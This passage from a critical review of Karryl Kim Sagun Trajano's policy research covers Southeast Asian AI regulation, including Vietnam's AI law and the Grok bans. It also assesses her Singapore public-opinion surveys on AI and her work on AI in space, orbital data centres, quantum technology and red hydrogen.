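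Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, three months after the brief, and the law took effect in March 2026. This fits Trajano's expectation that the region would move towards binding rules, but not the order she proposed. Vietnam, which she had described in the brief as short of infrastructure and fragmented in its governance, legislated before Singapore. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* describes binding AI legislation and instruments emerging in parts of Southeast Asia.

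Singapore has not taken her advice. According to the institute, the country has no general AI law and no immediate plans for one. It relies on existing laws, quick legislation on specific problems, and tests that let companies show how they have checked their systems. This partly addresses her complaint about legal gaps, because existing laws still bind AI companies. It does less about harms that lawmakers did not anticipate, because users have to wait for parliament to act.

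### Grok

Southeast Asian regulators faced another test in late December 2025, when Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines found xAI's first fixes insufficient and banned Grok within a few weeks, without a new AI law. They lifted the bans after the company further restricted image generation.

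Trajano wrote about the episode twice in January 2026. In *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* (2026), published by the Lowy Institute, she argued that the three countries were setting the pace on global AI governance norms. Four months earlier, she had looked to their neighbour Singapore for leadership. Eight days after the Lowy article, on 27 January, she published *Grok* (2026), an RSIS Commentary that presented the affair as an emerging "AI governance moment" for Southeast Asia.

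The bans are good evidence that middle-income countries can act against a powerful foreign company without waiting for a regional agreement. Their effect is harder to judge because regulators elsewhere were also pressing xAI at the time. Whether the three set a global norm depends on what other governments do in the next such case. A more cautious view, published in Fulcrum, is that Southeast Asian countries run a risk when they depend on foreign AI models. Blocking a harmful product doesn't give a country its own model.

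## Opinion surveys and joint work on space, quantum and energy

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano has advised ASEAN's members to study both expert and public opinion, and in May 2024 she did so in Singapore under a single NTU ethics approval. She and three colleagues surveyed about a thousand residents, and she and two others interviewed five space specialists. Two policy reports, and very probably a third, use the survey's data. She wrote all three with Ysa Marie Cayabyab of FIT.

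### The May 2024 survey

*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Trajano, Seet et al., 2025) presented the main results on 18 September 2025, sixteen months after the survey. The team had a background in social science. Besides Trajano and Cayabyab, its members were Edson Tandoc, Trajano's co-author on the harassment study, and Seth Seet Kai, a research associate at Tandoc's Centre for Information Integrity and the Internet.

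A polling company sent the online questionnaire to its panels of adults aged 21 and over, who earned points towards shopping vouchers. The team kept 1,014 of the 1,200 responses and weighted them by ethnicity to make up for the discarded ones.

The authors call the sample nationally representative, and its balance of men and women is close to the population's. But the respondents came from an online panel, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the country as a whole. Only 130 of them were 59 or older, and just 2.5% were foreign residents, so the results are unreliable for either group. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the error can be larger for a panel of volunteers.

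| Subject | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 34.7% somewhat familiar, 10.1% very familiar |
| Use of AI | 28.8% had never used it |
| AI will be used for good | 53.1% somewhat agreed, 11.8% strongly agreed |
| AI will be used to cause harm | 40.6% somewhat agreed, 10.2% strongly agreed |
| AI can be ethically trusted | 37.5% somewhat agreed, 38.1% were neutral |

Education had the strongest link with familiarity with AI, which was the main factor in how much people used it. Younger, richer and male respondents also tended to know more about it. Respondents listed 1,161 good uses of AI and 1,016 harms. Efficiency and productivity made up 42.4% of the good uses, and scams and other cybersecurity threats made up 46.3% of the harms.

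The paper reports that 601 respondents, or 71.3%, had used ChatGPT. But 601 is 59% of the full sample and 83% of the 722 people who had used AI at all, so the percentage has some other base, which the paper doesn't explain. The survey also asked people to list the AI applications they currently used, "for example, education and research". Education and research came top, with 40.6%. The example may well have prompted that answer, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the public associates AI mainly with study and personal productivity.

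Trajano and colleagues also suggest that fear of AI probably comes from a lack of knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. People who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to trust it to work ethically, but respondents with advanced degrees were the most aware of its harms. The AI education that the researchers recommend could therefore make people more worried, perhaps with good reason.

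They were also concerned that many of the 28.8% who said they had never used AI had encountered it in social media or online shopping without recognising it. This is plausible, but the survey recorded only whether people believed they had used it.

The paper's recommendations go well beyond the survey answers. It recommends AI lessons throughout the school curriculum, including the humanities, and more adult courses for older and lower-income people. It also recommends clear labels on AI systems and enforceable ethical guidelines, with a way to resolve complaints when AI causes harm. The labels probably fit the survey best, since they would help people who use AI without knowing it.

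The 2024 survey's figures on ChatGPT use were already old when they were published. *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026) reported that 64% of the 3,713 citizens and permanent residents in an Institute of Policy Studies survey from October and November 2025 used AI chatbots. That survey measured current use, while the 2024 one measured whether people had ever used ChatGPT, so a growth rate can't be calculated from the two results.

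### Trust and the US-China rivalry

*Trust as a Strategic Asset*, which RSIS published on 21 November 2025, has the same four authors. It very probably uses the May 2024 survey again. RSIS's summary doesn't date the survey, but it describes the data in the same words as before, as coming from a national online survey of adult residents. Trajano and Ang had presented a paper on the same subject in March 2025, so the data must be older than that.

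Respondents widely supported using AI, researching it and regulating it. They trusted the national government, local universities and the Singapore military to oversee it, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China. The summary gives no percentages for these findings.

The paper recommends a "domestically anchored" approach, in which national institutions that people already trust write and apply the rules. The US and China lead in AI, but Singapore residents trust neither to oversee it, so rules shaped by Singapore itself would start with more public confidence. The paper also predicts that this approach will give Singapore a place in international discussions of responsible AI.

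The results support the first part of this argument fairly well. People are more likely to accept rules from an institution they trust, although their trust doesn't make the rules good. The results show less about dependence on foreign technology. ChatGPT, an American product, was by far the most popular tool in the 2024 survey, so people evidently use AI from a country they would not want to govern it. The low confidence in international organisations is also a problem for Trajano's 2023 proposal for a single international AI body.

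Opinions of the two powers may have changed since the survey. *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, cites a regional survey that asked which side ASEAN should take if it had to choose. The share of Singapore respondents who picked China rose from 47.1% in 2025 to 66.3% in 2026. The question was not about AI, but a 19-point change in a year is a reason to repeat the trust questions.

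Trajano and Ang gave their March 2025 paper at the International Studies Association's conference in Chicago. RSIS lists it under two titles, *In Us We Trust?* and *Balancing Trust*. Trajano also presented a paper on AI as a social good at a British International Studies Association conference in Newcastle, and co-wrote two conference papers that year on AI and social resilience with Antara Chakraborthy and others.

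### Ethics and support for AI

In *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, Cayabyab and Trajano (2026) returned to the 1,014 responses two years after the survey. They used the Santa Clara Ethics Scale, on which people rate their own moral awareness and conduct. Respondents with higher scores were more familiar with AI, used it more often and were more supportive of its development, use and regulation. The link was strongest for regulation and weaker for familiarity and use. Support for regulation also rose with age, although older people used AI less.

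The paper takes this as evidence that ethical concern doesn't have to hold innovation back, and the data are consistent with that. But calling ethical engagement "a critical driver" of public support goes too far, because a single survey can't show which came first. The scale also relies on people's descriptions of themselves. People who readily agree with flattering statements about themselves may agree just as readily that AI deserves both support and regulation, which would produce the same pattern.

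Their recommendations include a national standard for teaching AI ethics, a citizens' advisory panel and an index of unequal access to AI. They also propose mandatory safeguards for high-impact government uses of AI, such as in healthcare and law enforcement. This proposal is a narrower version of Trajano's earlier case for binding rules.

### AI in Singapore's space sector

*AI in Space Technologies* (Trajano, Tsyrulneva and Chua, 2024) bases its case study on five interviews with specialists from government, business and academia. RSIS published it on 29 October 2024, and World Scientific reprinted it in January 2026 as a chapter of the book *Wiring the Domains*.

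Iuna Tsyrulneva is a Research Fellow at NTU's Earth Observatory of Singapore, where she studies the effects of climate change and the impact of technology on society. Chee Yong Sean Chua was a student research assistant at FIT while taking a master's degree in international relations. Trajano's author note describes her research as a mixture of policy, communication and information studies. The authors don't say who wrote which part, but they credit much of the technical material to the interviewees.

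They first claim that sustainability is the main reason Singapore combines AI with space technology. AI can steer satellites around debris and help map damage after a disaster. The best example comes from Tsyrulneva's own institution, where the Earth Observatory's remote sensing laboratory produced flood and damage maps for the UN World Food Programme within a week of Super Typhoon Rai striking the Philippines.

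The paper's second claim is that Singapore can specialise in data from the equator. Many satellites follow orbits at a steep angle to the equator and collect too little data there, which makes climate models less accurate. Indonesia's LAPAN-A2, launched in 2015, has an orbit tilted by only six degrees, so it passes over the country more often. The paper suggests that Singapore and Indonesia share data. This is a better remedy than AI alone, because two of the groups interviewed said that current AI could not fill the gap. The executive summary describes AI more optimistically, as a way to bridge global data gaps.

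Lastly, they claim that government, companies and universities work together but could do much more. Some companies don't want to share their satellite data, and most interviewees complained of a shortage of skilled people. To support this, the authors compare 2,800 graduates a year with 60,000 job openings, but those numbers come from a 2020 article and cover information and communications technology in general. Five interviews are enough to identify such problems but not to measure them in a sector that one interviewee put at about 50 companies.

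The paper concluded that Singapore needed a National Space Strategy to cover regulation, data sharing and training, and suggested the country's Office for Space Technology and Industry as the starting point. By February 2026, Singapore had announced a national space agency. Trajano and Tsyrulneva welcomed it but still called for a strategy.

Trajano also wrote about space on her own, arguing in *The use of space technologies for public health* (Sagun-Trajano, 2024) that these technologies could help countries catch up on the health goals that the pandemic had set back.

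### Sustainability and data centres in orbit

In *SpaceAI for Sustainability* (2025), Trajano and Tsyrulneva extended the case study to the rest of Southeast Asia. They argued that AI and space technology together can protect the environment on Earth and in orbit, and that the region would gain more from shared missions than from separate national programmes. The cluster's 2025 review lists this commentary, dated 22 December, under Trajano alone.

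Their evidence is a series of projects. The Philippine Space Agency applies AI to satellite images to detect landslides faster, and Thailand's THEOS-2 satellite takes high-resolution pictures of the Earth. Galassia-5, a satellite built at the National University of Singapore, is meant to detect ships on board and send down only the important information. These examples show that several countries have something to contribute. They don't show a net benefit to the environment, because the paper begins with AI's emissions, water use and electronic waste but never weighs those harms against the gains.

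The most specific proposal is federated learning, a way of training one AI model on data held in several places without moving the data. It would suit governments that don't want to hand over sensitive images. They would still have to agree on common formats and standards, which the region lacks, according to the paper.

Trajano and Tsyrulneva (2026) next considered a more speculative use of space, data centres in orbit. In *Can Southeast Asia extend its AI data centre advantage into Space?*, they discussed whether the region should help build them. The Lowy Institute published the article on 13 February, and RSIS ran an adapted version eleven days later. They noted that Southeast Asia's data centre industry is growing fast on land but that the region has announced no orbital projects, while American and Chinese companies are already developing orbital ones. They wanted the region to prepare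 now, without trying to build orbital data centres by itself.

They were frank about the technical obstacles:

- Space is cold, but it has no air to carry heat away, so a data centre needs large and heavy radiators.
- Radiation damages electronics and makes shielding necessary.
- Cloud and heavy rain, both common in the tropics, disrupt laser and high-frequency radio links to the ground.
- Launches produce emissions, which could cancel out the savings from solar power in orbit.

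They concluded that the first orbital data centres would mostly process data collected in space, such as satellite images. That seems right, though one of their reasons is weak. They wrote that delays of more than 100 milliseconds make it inefficient to send raw data to Earth, but a tenth of a second hardly matters for a large batch of images. Limited bandwidth, which they had mentioned in December, is the better reason.

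The obstacles also weaken the case for the region to hurry. A later article from the Lowy Institute lists heat, repairs and launch costs as unsolved problems, and says SpaceX has reportedly cautioned investors about the untested technology. Trajano and Tsyrulneva had cited SpaceX's plans as a sign of how quickly the US was moving. Their practical advice is more convincing. They proposed ground stations in several ASEAN countries, so that a satellite could send its data to a place with clear skies and undersea cables could carry it on to Singapore. Ordinary satellites could also use this network, so it would be useful even if orbital data centres never became common.

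### Quantum technology in ASEAN

Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to tackle certain problems that are too hard for ordinary machines. In an article for the Lowy Institute on 19 November 2025, Trajano (2025), in *Can ASEAN secure a quantum future?*, warned that most of Southeast Asia could become dependent on foreign suppliers of this technology. Export controls and limits on research collaboration were already making it harder to obtain. Malaysia, for example, was gaining access to quantum computers through partnerships with vendors more than by building up its own skills. She made three recommendations:

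1. **Formal regional coordination.** ASEAN should replace its ad hoc working groups with a dedicated mechanism to align standards, technical definitions and security protocols.
2. **Wider training.** Countries across the region should invest in education, local talent and work with industry, so that expertise spreads beyond a few elite institutions.
3. **A place in the next digital masterplan.** ASEAN should include quantum technology in its regional digital plan, since the 140-page 2025 edition does not mention it.

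The third is the easiest to carry out, but it would achieve little without money or a body responsible for the work. The first would do more, and ASEAN already has an ad hoc quantum committee to build on.

Her most urgent point was that the region should adopt new encryption methods that resist quantum computers, because a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that banks and governments rely on. Countries can start on this without owning a quantum computer, but she included it in her recommendations only as part of the "security protocols" that ASEAN should align. Her economic case is less precise. She cited a forecast that the global quantum industry will reach about US$97 billion by 2035, but that figure doesn't show how much Southeast Asia would lose by falling behind.

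### Red hydrogen

Trajano's energy work is mostly with Alvin Chew, who also wrote the article on fuel for fusion reactors in the cluster's 2025 review. Their commentary *Red Hydrogen for a More Sustainable Future in Aviation* (Chew and Trajano, 2024) begins with Singapore's plan to require sustainable aviation fuel from 2026, which would make flights more expensive. It presents red hydrogen, which usually means hydrogen made by splitting water with heat from a nuclear reactor, as a promising route to net-zero emissions by 2050. The commentary, dated 12 April 2024, became the chapter before the space case study in *Wiring the Domains*.

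### Seed grant and space recognition

FIT won a competitive Social Science and Humanities Research Seed Grant in 2025 with full professors from NTU. RSIS credits the grant to the team and doesn't name the professors, the project or the amount. In the same year, the International Space Challenge, organised by Space Faculty in Singapore, recognised Trajano as a space expert, though RSIS doesn't say what she did there. Her published space work is on policy and applications, so the title probably reflects expertise in those areas more than in engineering. She also spoke about AI and space at an Asian Development Bank event and on an industry panel at Satellite Asia, and represented RSIS in Sydney at an event on using space technology to protect coasts.
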